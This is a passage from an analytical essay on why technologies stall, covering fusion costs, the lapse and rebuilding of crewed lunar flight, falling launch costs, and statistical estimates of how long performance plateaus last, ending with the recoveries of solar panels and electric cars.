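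Böhnlein and colleagues consider such rates infeasible when compared with the record of fission. Lingxi Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They found that fusion plants mostly have features associated with slow cost declines in other technologies: large units, extreme complexity and some need to adapt each plant to its site. They estimate a learning rate of 2–8%, whereas earlier projections assumed 8–20%. Tang told the IET, a British engineering institution, that theirs is the first range with evidence behind it.

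If the first plant cost $12,600 per kilowatt, the tenth would cost about $9,500 at a learning rate of 8% and $11,800 at 2%. The cost would halve after about nine plants at the rate implied by the older studies, but only after more than 300 at 8%. The lower learning rates are based on analogy, because there are no fusion plants to measure, and costs might fall faster for a design that factories could mass-produce. But the older projections are not based on measurements either, and engineers who wanted funding for fusion had a reason to be optimistic.

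### How past forecasts fared

| Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Controlled fusion energy within two decades (Homi Bhabha, head of India's atomic programme) | Not achieved |
| 1976 | US demonstration plant between 1990 and 2005, depending on the budget | Not built; the money never came |
| 1980 | US demonstration plant by about 2000, in an act of Congress | Not built; the money never came |
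| 2006 | ITER starts in 2016 | Now due in 2034 |
| Before 2012 | NIF ignition by autumn 2012 | Achieved in December 2022 |
| 2021 | SPARC demonstrates net fusion energy in 2025 | Now due to start in 2027 |

All six forecasts were too optimistic, but not all for the same reason. The American forecasts of 1976 and 1980 assumed spending that never happened, so they do not show that the planners misjudged the technology. ITER and NIF were funded, and their forecasts were still wrong by ten years or more.

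The pessimists' forecasts were more accurate. In a letter to the review Inference, a physicist who had led MIT's tokamak facility recalled telling people for nearly 30 years that fusion would not reach the grid in his lifetime. He thought that prediction was safe if ITER was the only option. The Fusion Industry Association's *2025 Global Fusion Industry Report* (2025) argues that fusion is no longer perennially 20 years away, because companies are now building machines. This argument is stronger than it would have been in 2010, when no private machine could have challenged JET's record, but companies have also missed their target dates.

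SPARC will be the first real chance to beat JET's $Q$ of 0.63. If it does so in 2027, the stall in magnetic fusion will have lasted 30 years. If it fails and the field has to wait for ITER, the stall will last at least 42 years.

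## Crewed flight beyond low Earth orbit: an ability given up and rebuilt

Unlike fusion researchers, who are still waiting for a machine to be finished, the United States had working rockets and spacecraft for taking people to the Moon. It used them for nine flights there and stopped making them. Since then, nearly all crewed flights have stayed in low Earth orbit, mostly at around 400 km, about a thousandth of the distance to the Moon.

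Between December 1968 and December 1972, nine Apollo crews flew to the Moon and six of them landed. Twenty-four people made the trip, three of them twice, and twelve walked on the surface. Nobody went again until 1 April 2026, when NASA launched Artemis II. Its four astronauts launched in the Orion capsule on the Space Launch System (SLS) rocket. According to NASA (2026), they passed 4,067 miles (6,545 km) above the lunar surface, travelled as far as 252,756 miles from Earth and splashed down on 10 April.

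Artemis II flew only 1.6% farther from Earth than Apollo 13 did in 1970. According to OPB's *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown* (2026), the crew neither landed on the Moon nor orbited it. Apollo 8 had orbited it ten times in 1968. Artemis II ended a 53-year gap in crewed flights to the Moon, but nobody has landed there for almost 54 years.

### Why the flights stopped

NASA's share of federal spending rose and fell within about a decade:

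| Year | Share of US federal spending | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.5% | First American crewed flight a year away |
| 1963 | 2.3% | Apollo in development |
| 1966 | 4.4% | Peak |
| 1969 | 2.3% | First landing |
| 1972 | 1.5% | Last landing |
| 1975 | 1.0% | Last Apollo capsule flies, in Earth orbit |
| 1990 | 1.0% | Shuttle flights, space station in design |
| 2010 | 0.5% | Second attempt to return to the Moon collapses |
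| 2024 | 0.4% | Artemis II in preparation |

NASA's share of the federal budget exaggerates the decline in its spending, because the budget grew. After inflation, NASA spent a little over 40% as much in 2024 as in 1966. Its spending began to fall three years before the first Moon landing, and in August 1968 NASA's head, James Webb, stopped production of the Saturn V rocket after the fifteenth. NASA cancelled three planned landings in 1970, and two of the finished rockets never flew.

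President Kennedy had set the goal of a Moon landing by the end of the 1960s in order to beat the Soviet Union. He told Webb in a recorded meeting in 1962 that he was not that interested in space. Once development spending had peaked, the government had no reason to start another programme of that size, and in July 1969 it won the race. The Soviet Moon rocket failed on all four launches between 1969 and 1972, so no rival followed. In September 1969 a group led by Vice-President Spiro Agnew proposed a lunar base and a trip to Mars. President Nixon rejected most of the plan and in January 1972 approved a reusable space shuttle, which could reach only low Earth orbit.

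Lack of money therefore doesn't fully explain why flights to the Moon stopped. The shuttle programme eventually cost about $230 billion in 2020 dollars, nearly as much as Apollo's $257 billion. The United States could have afforded more flights to the Moon if it had wanted them more than the shuttle.

Nobody else was willing to pay for crewed flights to the Moon. Telephone companies and broadcasters bought satellites from the mid-1960s, but flights to the Moon would have given them nothing to sell. Private demand was still weak half a century later. The Japanese billionaire Yusaku Maezawa booked a flight around the Moon in 2018 and cancelled it in 2024, before the spacecraft was ready.

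Robots gave scientists a cheaper alternative to crewed missions. In September 1970 the Soviet probe Luna 16 brought back 101 grams of lunar soil without risking anyone's life. Apollo's astronauts brought back 382 kg, and chose their samples far better than a 1970 robot could. But Perseverance, the rover that NASA landed on Mars in 2021, cost about $2.7 billion, roughly 1% of what Apollo did. Science had never been the main reason for Apollo, so robots probably did not end it, but they left scientists with little reason to campaign for its return.

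### Why a Moon trip multiplies mass

A rocket gains speed by throwing propellant out of the back, and it has to carry the propellant for later manoeuvres while it performs the earlier ones. The rocket equation, which the Russian teacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, gives the result:

$$\frac{m_{\text{start}}}{m_{\text{end}}} = e^{\Delta v / v_e}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the change of speed and $v_e$ is the exhaust speed. Because the relation is exponential, the ratios for successive manoeuvres multiply. The table works backwards from one tonne that lands on the Moon and returns to Earth. It uses exhaust speeds of 4.1 km/s for leaving Earth orbit and 3.05 km/s near the Moon, close to those of Apollo's engines.

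| Manoeuvre | Change of speed, km/s | Mass multiplied by | Tonnes needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave lunar orbit for Earth | 1.0 | 1.39 | 1.4 |
| Climb from the surface to lunar orbit | 1.85 | 1.83 | 2.5 |
| Descend to the surface | 2.0 | 1.93 | 4.9 |
| Brake into lunar orbit | 0.9 | 1.34 | 6.6 |
| Leave low Earth orbit | 3.1 | 2.13 | 14 |
| Reach low Earth orbit, on a Saturn V | about 9.4 | 21 | about 300 |

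Each extra tonne taken all the way therefore adds about 300 tonnes to the launch mass, compared with 21 for a tonne taken only to low orbit. The true figure is higher than 300, because the calculation leaves out the lunar craft's tanks and engines.

Apollo's designers reduced the launch mass by leaving the capsule for the return journey in lunar orbit while a light lander went down. A tonne taken to lunar orbit and back without landing needs only about 80 tonnes at launch. Apollo 11 still weighed about 2,900 tonnes at launch and about five when it came home. NASA could not fly a cheap, partial version of a landing, so once it lost its giant rocket, it needed another or a way to combine the payloads of several launches in orbit.

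### Two failed restarts

In July 1989, on the twentieth anniversary of the first Moon landing, President George H. W. Bush proposed the Space Exploration Initiative: a space station, then a return to the Moon, then people on Mars. NASA's 90-day study led to cost estimates of around $500 billion over two or three decades, about forty times the agency's 1990 budget. Congress was trying to reduce the deficit and refused nearly all the money, and the Soviet rivalry that had justified Apollo was ending. The initiative ended before anyone had built much hardware.

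The second attempt got further. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, President George W. Bush decided to retire the shuttle and return to the Moon by 2020. The programme, Constellation, was to include two new rockets, the Orion capsule and a lander. Its funding never reached the planned level. In 2009 a review led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, found that the programme needed about $3 billion more a year, and that on existing budgets a landing would slip well into the 2030s, if it happened at all. President Obama proposed cancelling it in 2010, after NASA had spent about $9 billion on it.

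That October, Congress passed a law that preserved Orion and ordered NASA to build SLS by the end of 2016, using existing shuttle and Constellation contracts where practicable. SLS first flew in November 2022.

Both restarts depended on a president's promise being funded in later budgets, and a lunar programme takes longer than two presidential terms. Constellation's lander would have braked both itself and Orion into lunar orbit, so Orion did not need much propellant of its own. The lander was cancelled but Orion was kept, which still causes problems. Loupia (2026), in *La NASA prépare une solution à un vieux problème d'Orion*, reports that the capsule cannot reach a low lunar orbit and still get home. By the figures in the table, entering and leaving that orbit requires a total velocity change of about 1.9 km/s, and Orion can manage about 1.3 km/s.

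### What rebuilding took

NASA still has the blueprints for the Saturn V, despite a popular story that it lost them, but it did lose knowledge that the drawings left out. When NASA engineers took apart one of the rocket's F-1 engines in the early 2010s, they found that the 1960s builders had finished each engine by hand, with adjustments that nobody had recorded. By then many of the suppliers had closed or moved on to other work. Apollo had employed about 400,000 people at its peak in the mid-1960s, and more than half of those jobs had gone by 1970.

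Even a material that once worked can be hard to bring back, as Orion's heat shield shows. NASA chose Avcoat, which had protected the Apollo capsules, but manufacturers had to recreate it with slightly different ingredients. Apollo workers had filled hundreds of thousands of small cells with Avcoat by hand, but NASA switched to large blocks for Orion's first lunar flight. On that flight, the uncrewed Artemis I in 2022, pieces of charred material broke away unexpectedly. Investigators eventually found that gas had built up inside the blocks, and the inquiry helped delay Artemis II from 2024 to 2026.

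SLS is expensive even though it reuses shuttle hardware. It uses the shuttle's main engines, and NASA had 16 left over. NASA agreed to pay about $3.5 billion for 24 new ones, including the cost of restarting production, or almost $150 million per engine. In 2021, NASA's inspector general estimated that the agency would spend $93 billion on Artemis as a whole by 2025. That is over a third of the cost of Apollo, and it did not produce a landing. The inspector general also estimated that each early launch of SLS and Orion would cost $4.1 billion, not counting development.

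Skills are also hard to keep when flights are rare. In a speech reproduced in *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026), Isaacman recalled that Apollo's first landing came nine months after its first crewed splashdown. Artemis's second flight came more than three years after its first. In February 2026 Isaacman added a mission before the Artemis landing, partly to rebuild what he called "muscle memory", according to WTOP's *NASA adds another moon mission to Artemis program* (2026).

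Suppliers remain a weak point. *"Lengthy Note" From Jared Isaacman To NASA* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces a September email in which Isaacman told staff that managers were pressing subcontractors for late valves and actuators, and that NASA was making some components itself. Isaacman blames the delays on inertia and past decisions, an explanation that supports his wish to change how the agency works. But the late parts are consistent with a supply chain that has had little regular business.

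### Why launches became cheap

The average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit also changed little for decades. Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, calculated in 2018 that it stayed near $18,500 from 1970 to 2000. The table compares this average with the costs for individual rockets, in dollars from around 2020. The SLS figure is the inspector general's $2.2 billion per rocket divided by the 95 tonnes it can lift.

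| Launcher | In use | Approximate cost per kg to low orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn V | 1967–73 | $5,000–10,000 |
| Average of major launchers | 1970–2000 | $18,500 |
| Space shuttle | 1981–2011 | $54,500 |
| Falcon 9 | since 2010 | $2,700–4,000 |
| SLS | since 2022 | $23,000 |

The Saturn V was cheap per kilogram, so the price per kilogram cannot explain why Apollo ended. A Moon trip was still expensive because it required launching so much mass. The shuttle was mostly reusable, yet it cost more per kilogram than any other launcher in the table. Its planners had expected dozens of flights a year, but it never made more than nine, and technicians had to overhaul it after each flight.

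The fall came with Falcon 9, built by the private company SpaceX. About 90% of the fall from the old average to the lowest price in the table came before SpaceX reused a booster, so the dates do not fit well with reuse, the usual explanation. In 2013 SpaceX was advertising a launch for $56.5 million that could carry about 13 tonnes, or $4,300 per kilogram. It first recovered a booster in December 2015 and first reused one in 2017. The company made most parts itself and accepted fixed prices. It developed Falcon 9 for about $300 million, while NASA estimated with its cost model that a traditional government programme would have spent nearly $4 billion.

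Reuse mattered more for how often SpaceX could fly. If $F$ is what a launch organisation costs each year whether or not it flies, $N$ is the number of flights and $v$ is the extra cost of each one, then

$$\text{cost per flight} = \frac{F}{N} + v$$

For illustration, if $F$ were $1 billion and $v$ were $20 million, four flights a year would cost $270 million each and 130 flights would cost $28 million each. SpaceX made more than 130 Falcon launches in 2024. About two-thirds carried satellites for Starlink, its own internet service, so the company created much of the demand for its rockets.

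The commercial satellite market alone had not been enough to bring launch prices down much, even though Europe's Ariane rockets had served it since the 1980s. SpaceX also needed the government. It was almost out of money in December 2008, when a NASA contract to supply the space station rescued it. The important difference from Apollo was that NASA became one customer among several, so Falcon 9 would probably have kept flying if NASA had stopped buying launches in 2020.

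### How far this has reached the Moon

Cheap launches have already changed crewed flight in low orbit, where SpaceX has carried NASA's astronauts since 2020 and private passengers since 2021. The furthest a private crew has gone from Earth is about 1,400 km, less than 0.5% of the way to the Moon. Isaacman commanded that flight in 2024, before he joined NASA. Artemis II flew on SLS, which costs about as much per kilogram as rockets typically did last century.

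However, NASA is using the new way of building rockets for its landers. It signed contracts with SpaceX in 2021 and with Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, in 2023. The companies will own the landers and sell NASA the trips. NASA OIG, the inspector general's office, reported in March 2026 that the value of the fixed-price contracts had grown by only 6% for SpaceX and less than 1% for Blue Origin. By then NASA had committed nearly $7 billion to landers, and it was expected to spend more than $18 billion by 2030. But the same report found both companies behind schedule, and SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* highlights the report's criticism that the uncrewed test landings will not fully match the crewed ones.

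SpaceX's lander is a version of Starship, a much larger rocket meant to be fully reusable. It would reach low orbit with nearly empty tanks and refuel there, so a single launch wouldn't have to carry everything. If it weighs 120 tonnes empty and has an exhaust speed of 3.7 km/s, it would need about 880 tonnes of propellant, or nine tanker loads of 100 tonnes, to get from Earth orbit to the lunar surface and back up to lunar orbit. The real number will be higher because supercold propellant boils off and the lander also has to push Orion towards the Moon.

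Werner (2026), in *SpaceX Starship Will Need To Re-Fuel 22 Times In Space*, puts the number of refuelling launches at 22 and notes that no rocket has yet refuelled in space. Dinner (2026), in *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*, describes the number as unknown and says the refuelling will happen in two orbits. At $100 million each, 22 launches would cost as much as one SLS rocket, so the plan saves money only if Starship becomes cheap to fly. In October, Mogg (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship Needs To Be Fully Operational By 2028*, observed that SpaceX still had to prove it could do more than reach orbit.

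As of late 2026, NASA's plan has two main steps. ECOticias' *NASA is targeting summer 2027 for Artemis III* (2026) reports that Artemis III will spend about 14 days in low Earth orbit, docking Orion with test versions of both landers. Artemis IV will then try to land two people in 2028. NASA will choose between the landers only when tests show which is ready, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). Each company building a lander must first complete an uncrewed demonstration.

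Earlier dates have not held:

| Plan dating from | Landing planned for |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 2020 |
| 2019 | 2024 |
| 2021 | 2025 |
| January 2024 | September 2026 |
| December 2024 | Mid-2027 |
| Mid-2025 | 2028 |

The latest target date has also slipped. In February NASA was aiming for early 2028, but by October it was aiming for the end of that year, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Updates Human Moon Mission Plans* (2026).

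In 2023 GAO, the US government's audit office, noted that NASA had allowed 79 months to develop the lander, 13 fewer than its major projects took on average. GAO calculated that at the average pace, the landing would be delayed until early 2027. Even that date now looks at least a year too early, perhaps because most of the projects in the average did not carry people.

The landing schedule is at least converging, unlike ITER's. Since 2019 the landing date has slipped by about four years while seven and a half years have passed, so each year of work has brought it about half a year closer. At that rate the landing would happen in 2031. Isaacman expects China to be able to land its own astronauts within three years, giving the United States its first rival since the early 1970s.

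## Estimating how long stalls usually last

Supersonic flight, fission, fusion and crewed deep-space flight are in this comparison because they stalled for decades, so they can't show how long stalls usually last. Estimating that requires a larger sample that also includes short stalls. The closest available sample is the 2023 collection of plateaus by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology to learn what to expect from AI.

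### Eighteen plateaus in eleven series

AI Impacts examined 11 series of performance data. It found 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted between 5 and 53 years and averaged 21. Performance therefore improved little or not at all for nearly half of the time. In the table, a plus sign marks a plateau that had not clearly ended when the data stopped.

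| Measure | Years covered | Plateaus: starting year and length in years |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1920–1970 | 1940: 30+ |
| Pulling force of locomotives | 1904–1967 | 1955: 10+ |
| Efficiency of steam power plants | 1920–1970 | 1933: 5; 1943: 5; 1960: 10+ |
| Human altitude record | 1920–2023 | 1935: 16; 1970: 53+ |
| Land speed record | 1898–1997 | 1909: 12; 1939: 24; 1970: 27 |
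| Tallest structure | 1950–2020 | 1963: 46 |
| Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 1910–2020 | 1988: 27 |
| Energy of particle accelerators | 1930–2010 | 1935: 5; 1960: 20 |
| Brightest artificial light | 1936–2010 | 1943: 17; 1976: 19 |
| Optical fibre, data rate times distance | 1975–2000 | 1985: 5 |
| Longest bridge span | 1900–2020 | 1937: 45 |

The compiler dated the plateaus by eye and ran no statistical tests, but the dates are less arbitrary than that suggests, at least for the long plateaus. New York's Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge beat the Golden Gate's span by 1.4% in 1964, and the compiler reasonably ignored it. The plateau in the table ends at about the time of Britain's Humber Bridge, which was 10% longer than the Golden Gate, so the 10% rule would have given nearly the same end date. The two accelerator entries are more doubtful, because energies kept rising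 in those years, though more slowly.

### The yearly chance that a stall ends

The average of 21 years is too low, because it treats the unfinished plateaus as if they had ended on the day the data ran out. Statisticians handle such censored observations by counting the years but not an ending. The 18 plateaus add up to 376 years. Fourteen of them ended, so the chance of ending in any one year is roughly

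$$h = \frac{\text{plateaus that ended}}{\text{total years on a plateau}} = \frac{14}{376} \approx 3.7\%$$

If that chance stays the same from year to year, the share of stalls that last longer than $t$ years is $e^{-ht}$. Half end within $\ln 2 / h$, or about 19 years. The mean is longer, at 27 years, because a few stalls last a very long time. About 39% reach 25 years and so count as lasting.

A sample this small is sensitive to how the analyst treats individual plateaus:

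| Treatment of the data | Endings | Years | Chance of ending per year | Median length, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four plateaus unfinished | 14 | 376 | 3.7% | 19 |
| All 18 counted as ended | 18 | 376 | 4.8% | 14 |
| Locomotive plateau counted as ended | 15 | 376 | 4.0% | 17 |
| Altitude plateau ended by Artemis II | 15 | 379 | 4.0% | 18 |
| Altitude plateau from 1970 left out | 14 | 323 | 4.3% | 16 |
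| Accelerator slowdowns left out | 12 | 351 | 3.4% | 20 |

The altitude plateau that began in 1970 is the same stall as the gap in crewed flight beyond low Earth orbit, so it should be left out of any sample meant to be independent of the four cases. If it stays in, whether it counts as over depends on the threshold, because Artemis II's gain of 1.6% doesn't end the plateau under the 10% rule.

Chance adds more uncertainty to the estimate than any of these choices. With only 14 endings, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate is about 2% to 6%, which puts the median length between 11 and 34 years. That range is too narrow because the formula assumes that the plateaus are independent. Several of them began between 1937 and 1943, and AI Impacts notes that the Second World War changed research priorities in many fields at once.

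The assumption of a constant rate fits the data fairly well. Plateaus ended at a rate of 3.4% a year during their first 20 years and 4.5% a year after that, although the second figure rests on only five endings. So there is no sign that plateaus become harder to end as they age. A standard method that doesn't assume a constant rate gives a median length of 20 years and, as before, 39% of plateaus lasting at least 25 years.

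The more serious problem is that the collection probably misses short plateaus. It contains none of less than five years and four of exactly five, which suggests that anything shorter was too small to notice on a graph. If each plateau had to last five years to get into the sample, those first five years should not count towards the rate. Leaving them out for all 18 plateaus removes 90 years from the total, so the rate becomes 14 endings in 286 years, or 4.9% a year. If the four that ended at exactly five years don't count as endings either, it is 10 in 286, or 3.5%. A stall that has already lasted five years would then typically last another 14 to 20 years.

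For a stall that has just begun, short stalls missing from the table could greatly change the estimate. If, for illustration, there was one unrecorded pause for every plateau in the table, and these pauses averaged two and a half years, they would add 18 endings but only 45 years. The yearly rate would double to 7.6%. Half of all stalls would be over within five years, but the outlook for a stall in its sixth year would not change.

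### One S-curve or a staircase

Marketing research provides evidence that short pauses are common. The traditional view is that a technology's performance follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off as the design approaches its limits. On this view, a technology that plateaus late in its life has stopped improving for good, and progress resumes only when another technology replaces it. If performance instead rises in irregular steps, plateaus are normal and are little help in predicting what comes next.

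Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, tested both pictures on 25 technologies for lighting, computer memory, displays, printing, data transfer and car batteries. For each year they recorded the best performance of any product on sale. They hid the last five years of data and had several models predict them. Their own model, Step And Wait, predicts how long performance will stay flat and how large the next jump will be. Errors are measured on a logarithmic scale, where 0.24 means a prediction was off by about 27%.

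| Model, using past performance only | Median error over five years |
|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 |
| No change at all | 0.24 |
| Three kinds of S-curve | 0.27–0.31 |
| Steady exponential growth | 0.45 |

Step And Wait did best, and adding information such as a technology's age and number of competitors reduced its error to 0.13. Over five years, assuming that a technology would not improve at all (second row) gave a smaller median error than any of the S-curves and about half the error of exponential growth.

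The average wait between steps ranged from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to 19.7 years for the incandescent bulb. The median across the 25 technologies was 4.5 years, less than a quarter of the median from the plateau data. Much of that gap arises because Sood and colleagues counted any improvement, however small, as a step. A technology that improved by 1% every four years would have short waits in their data but would look stalled on a graph.

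They also found that waits are shorter for newer technologies, which would mean that estimates from old data are too long. This finding deserves some caution because their data end in 2009 and include technologies introduced in 2002 and 2004. Those technologies could not have shown a 20-year wait, while the incandescent bulb had 130 years in which to show one.

AI Impacts combines the two pictures by suggesting that engineers improve a basic design until they reach its best version, and progress then stops until somebody introduces a new design. Each design follows something like an S-curve, and the series looks like a staircase. For example, lasers raised the greatest available intensity of artificial light ten-billion-fold in 16 years, and then the record did not rise for another 19.

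Progress after a stall can also be much faster than before it. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, calculates that the record intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945 and about every six months for 15 years after the invention of the laser. In telecommunications, data rate times distance doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years afterwards. He offers this as a loose pattern and names computer hardware as an exception. Still, it means the length of a stall doesn't determine how far behind its old trend a technology will be ten years after the stall ends.

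### Cost trends that mostly continued

A different approach is to ask how often a technology that has been improving stops. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for costs. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y$, changes each year by a fixed trend $\mu$ plus a random shock $n$:

$$y_{t} = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

They then put themselves in the position of a forecaster at each point in the past, estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes, and compared the forecast with what happened. That gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies. The errors grew with time much as the theory predicts. If $K$ is the typical size of a yearly shock, $m$ the number of past changes used and $\tau$ the number of years ahead, the expected squared error, ignoring any correlation between one year's shock and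 the next, is

$$K^2\,\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the error from accumulated shocks, and the second is the error from misestimating the trend. With five past changes, the typical forecast error is about 1.5 times the size of a typical yearly shock one year ahead and nearly 8 times that size ten years ahead.

These formulas also give the chance that a technology will be no cheaper in ten years. If its cost has fallen by about 10% a year over five years of data, with shocks of the size the study found typical at that pace, the chance is between 6% and 7%. Farmer and Lafond made a more careful calculation for solar panels, using a longer record, and put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at roughly 5%. They concluded that trends do sometimes break, but not so often or so badly that forecasting from them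 is useless.

Those results are reassuring about whether a stall will begin, but they are little help in estimating how long one would last. In the model, a stall is a run of bad luck, after which the old trend resumes. Many of the series have only 15 or 20 data points, too few to contain a stall of 25 years. The study also began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, because they showed no statistically significant fall in cost. Some of the others dropped, such as crude oil and maize, are commodities that few people would expect to get steadily cheaper. But because the study excluded fission for its rising costs, it can't show that cases like fission are rare.

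### Hyped technologies and investment busts

People who expect a disappointing technology to recover often cite the hype cycle, a chart that the consultancy Gartner publishes each year. In the chart, expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb to a plateau, where the technology goes mainstream. If most technologies followed this pattern, a slump would usually be followed by success.

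The investor Michael Mullany reviewed 20 years of Gartner's hype cycle charts, which together featured more than 200 technologies, and found that only a handful had moved through the cycle more or less as drawn. His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had done "Not that well." *Worth Reading* (2020), a short notice of the review on a computer networking blog, lists two of his other conclusions, that many technologies simply die and that others make progress when nobody is looking.

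*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) estimated that only about a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole hype cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out. This is much gloomier than the plateau data, in which 14 of 18 plateaus ended, but the trough is a drop in enthusiasm and adoption rather than a stall in performance.

People also disagree about how long the cycle takes. Gartner says three to five years is common, while an interviewee in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* says 10 to 30. His example is software for managing customer relationships, which took about 20. He also says that a technology sometimes changes its name as it comes out of the trough. A researcher who tracks technologies by name would count such a recovery as a failure, so the true share of failures may be lower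 than six in ten. Neural networks would be easy to miss in this way because they survived the second AI winter under other names.

William Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 investment booms that required building something physical, such as railways or power stations. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that three in four of these booms ended in a bust, and that share prices in those busts fell by a median of 58% within three years of the peak.

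A fall in share prices may or may not come with a stall in the technology, as two of their own examples show. American nuclear power had a bust in the 1970s, and construction has never recovered. British bicycle makers had a bust in the 1890s, but cycling later became cheap everyday transport for millions of people. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes the American railway bust of 1873, when companies tried to sell more bonds than investors wanted and many went bankrupt. The network more than doubled in the following 20 years. Canals, however, lost their business to the railways and did not get it back. A bust can cause a stall by cutting off money for the next project, but the three-in-four figure doesn't measure how often that happens or how long the stall lasts.

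### How the samples distort the answer

If 39% of stalls reach 25 years, there is only about a 2% chance that four stalls picked at random would all last that long. The four in this comparison did because they were chosen from well-known cases, such as Concorde and Apollo. Choosing famous cases makes stalls look longer than they usually are, because short ones, such as the five years from 1985 when optical fibre stopped improving, are mostly forgotten.

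The plateau data have a milder form of the same bias. Eight of the eleven series come from AI Impacts' earlier search for sudden jumps in technology. Korzekwa acknowledges that the candidates were crowd-sourced and the search favoured technologies with clear measures of progress. He also observes that notable advances often follow long stagnation. A search for jumps will therefore tend to find long plateaus, which makes stalls look longer. It will also tend to find plateaus that ended, which makes stalls look shorter. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

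Most of the series also consist of records, which change only when someone beats every earlier result. Engineers could still make bridges cheaper and safer during the 45 years when the longest span hardly grew. Records therefore exaggerate how long a technology as a whole stood still. Occasionally they understate a stall, because one expensive effort can break a record without restarting progress.

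Leaving out abandoned technologies biases the estimate in the opposite direction, and probably by more than records do. Once people give up on a technology, nobody publishes its performance every year. A series on the speed of passenger airships would stop in the late 1930s, so a researcher looking for long, continuous data would never pick it. The missing stalls are the ones that didn't end, so every estimate based on surviving series is too short. The same bias affects the estimate from Sood and colleagues, who included only technologies that had reached the market. The Economist's rough figure of six in ten does include some abandoned technologies.

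The last distortion comes from how broadly one defines the technology. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies, found that funding for computer vision fell 67% from its peak and funding for office automation fell 86% in two years. Private investment in AI as a whole never stayed below half its earlier level for long, because the money moved to the next idea. These figures measure funding, but performance probably follows a similar pattern, since a field can keep advancing while one technique after another stalls. The plateau data use narrow measures, such as tractor fuel efficiency and locomotive pulling force, so they will tend to overstate how long a whole field stalls.

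A median of 19 years is likely too long for a stall that is just beginning, because the short pauses that went unrecorded probably matter most in that case. Once a stall has lasted five years, the missing technologies that died out matter more, and an estimate of another 14 to 20 years may well be too short.

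## Finding the features that separate lasting stalls from temporary ones

In the plateau data, a stall had about a 4% chance of ending in any given year, but that is an average over very different technologies. An analyst who knew which kinds of technology recover could make a better estimate. Finding out requires comparing the four lasting stalls with other technologies, because whatever the four have in common may be just as common among technologies that recovered. All four needed highly trained engineers, for example, but so did computer chips. As in the earlier comparison of national nuclear programmes, a cause should be present where progress stopped and absent where it continued or resumed.

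Solar panels and electric cars are the main contrasts. The earlier case histories include two more: launches to low Earth orbit, which became cheap after a long stall, and China's nuclear programme.

### How solar panels and electric cars recovered

Solar panels had two setbacks, both too short to count as stalls under the ten-year rule. In the mid-1980s oil became cheap again, the US government cut its support for solar power, and oil companies closed or sold their solar businesses. From about 2004 to 2008, panels stopped getting cheaper because manufacturers ran short of purified silicon. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, put the cost of a panel at $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. The cost therefore fell by about 9% a year until 2001 and 11% a year afterwards.

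Much of the fall came from modest improvements that multiplied together. Silicon, a large part of the cost of early panels, shows how. Ignoring the gaps between cells,

$$\text{silicon cost per watt} = \frac{\text{thickness} \times \text{density} \times \text{price}}{\text{share used} \times 0.1\ \text{W/cm}^2 \times \text{efficiency} \times \text{yield}}$$

where 0.1 watts per square centimetre is the power of full sunlight. The data from Kavlak and colleagues give these results:

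| | 1980 | 2012 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness of the silicon, mm | 0.50 | 0.18 | 2.8-fold |
| Share of the silicon that manufacturers used | 20% | 45% | 2.3-fold |
| Price of silicon per kg | $126 | $26 | 4.8-fold |
| Efficiency: share of sunlight turned into electricity | 8% | 15.2% | 1.9-fold |
| Yield: share of output without faults | 75% | 95% | 1.3-fold |
| Silicon cost per watt | $12.20 | $0.17 | 73-fold |

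Manufacturers could try most of these changes on the next batch of panels and sell panels that were only slightly better than last year's. They also had customers at every price, first for satellites and then for remote radio relays, navigation buoys and pocket calculators. In *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, an interview with David Roberts, the innovation researcher Tobias Schmidt credited German and Spanish subsidies with expanding the industry beyond niche markets. Kavlak and colleagues found that research was the most important cause of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012, but that economies of scale were almost as important after 2001. A typical factory made 1 megawatt of panels a year in 1980 and 1,000 megawatts a year in 2012.

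Electric cars took far longer to come back. In 1900 they made up more than a third of the cars built in the United States. Petrol cars then became cheaper and easier to start, and by the mid-1930s electric cars had almost vanished. The main problem was the battery. A car that needs 50 kilowatt-hours to travel 300 km would have to carry about 1.7 tonnes of lead-acid batteries, but only about 300 kg of modern lithium-ion ones. General Motors introduced an electric car in 1996, under pressure from a Californian rule on zero-emission cars, but it leased only about 1,100 and later scrapped most of them.

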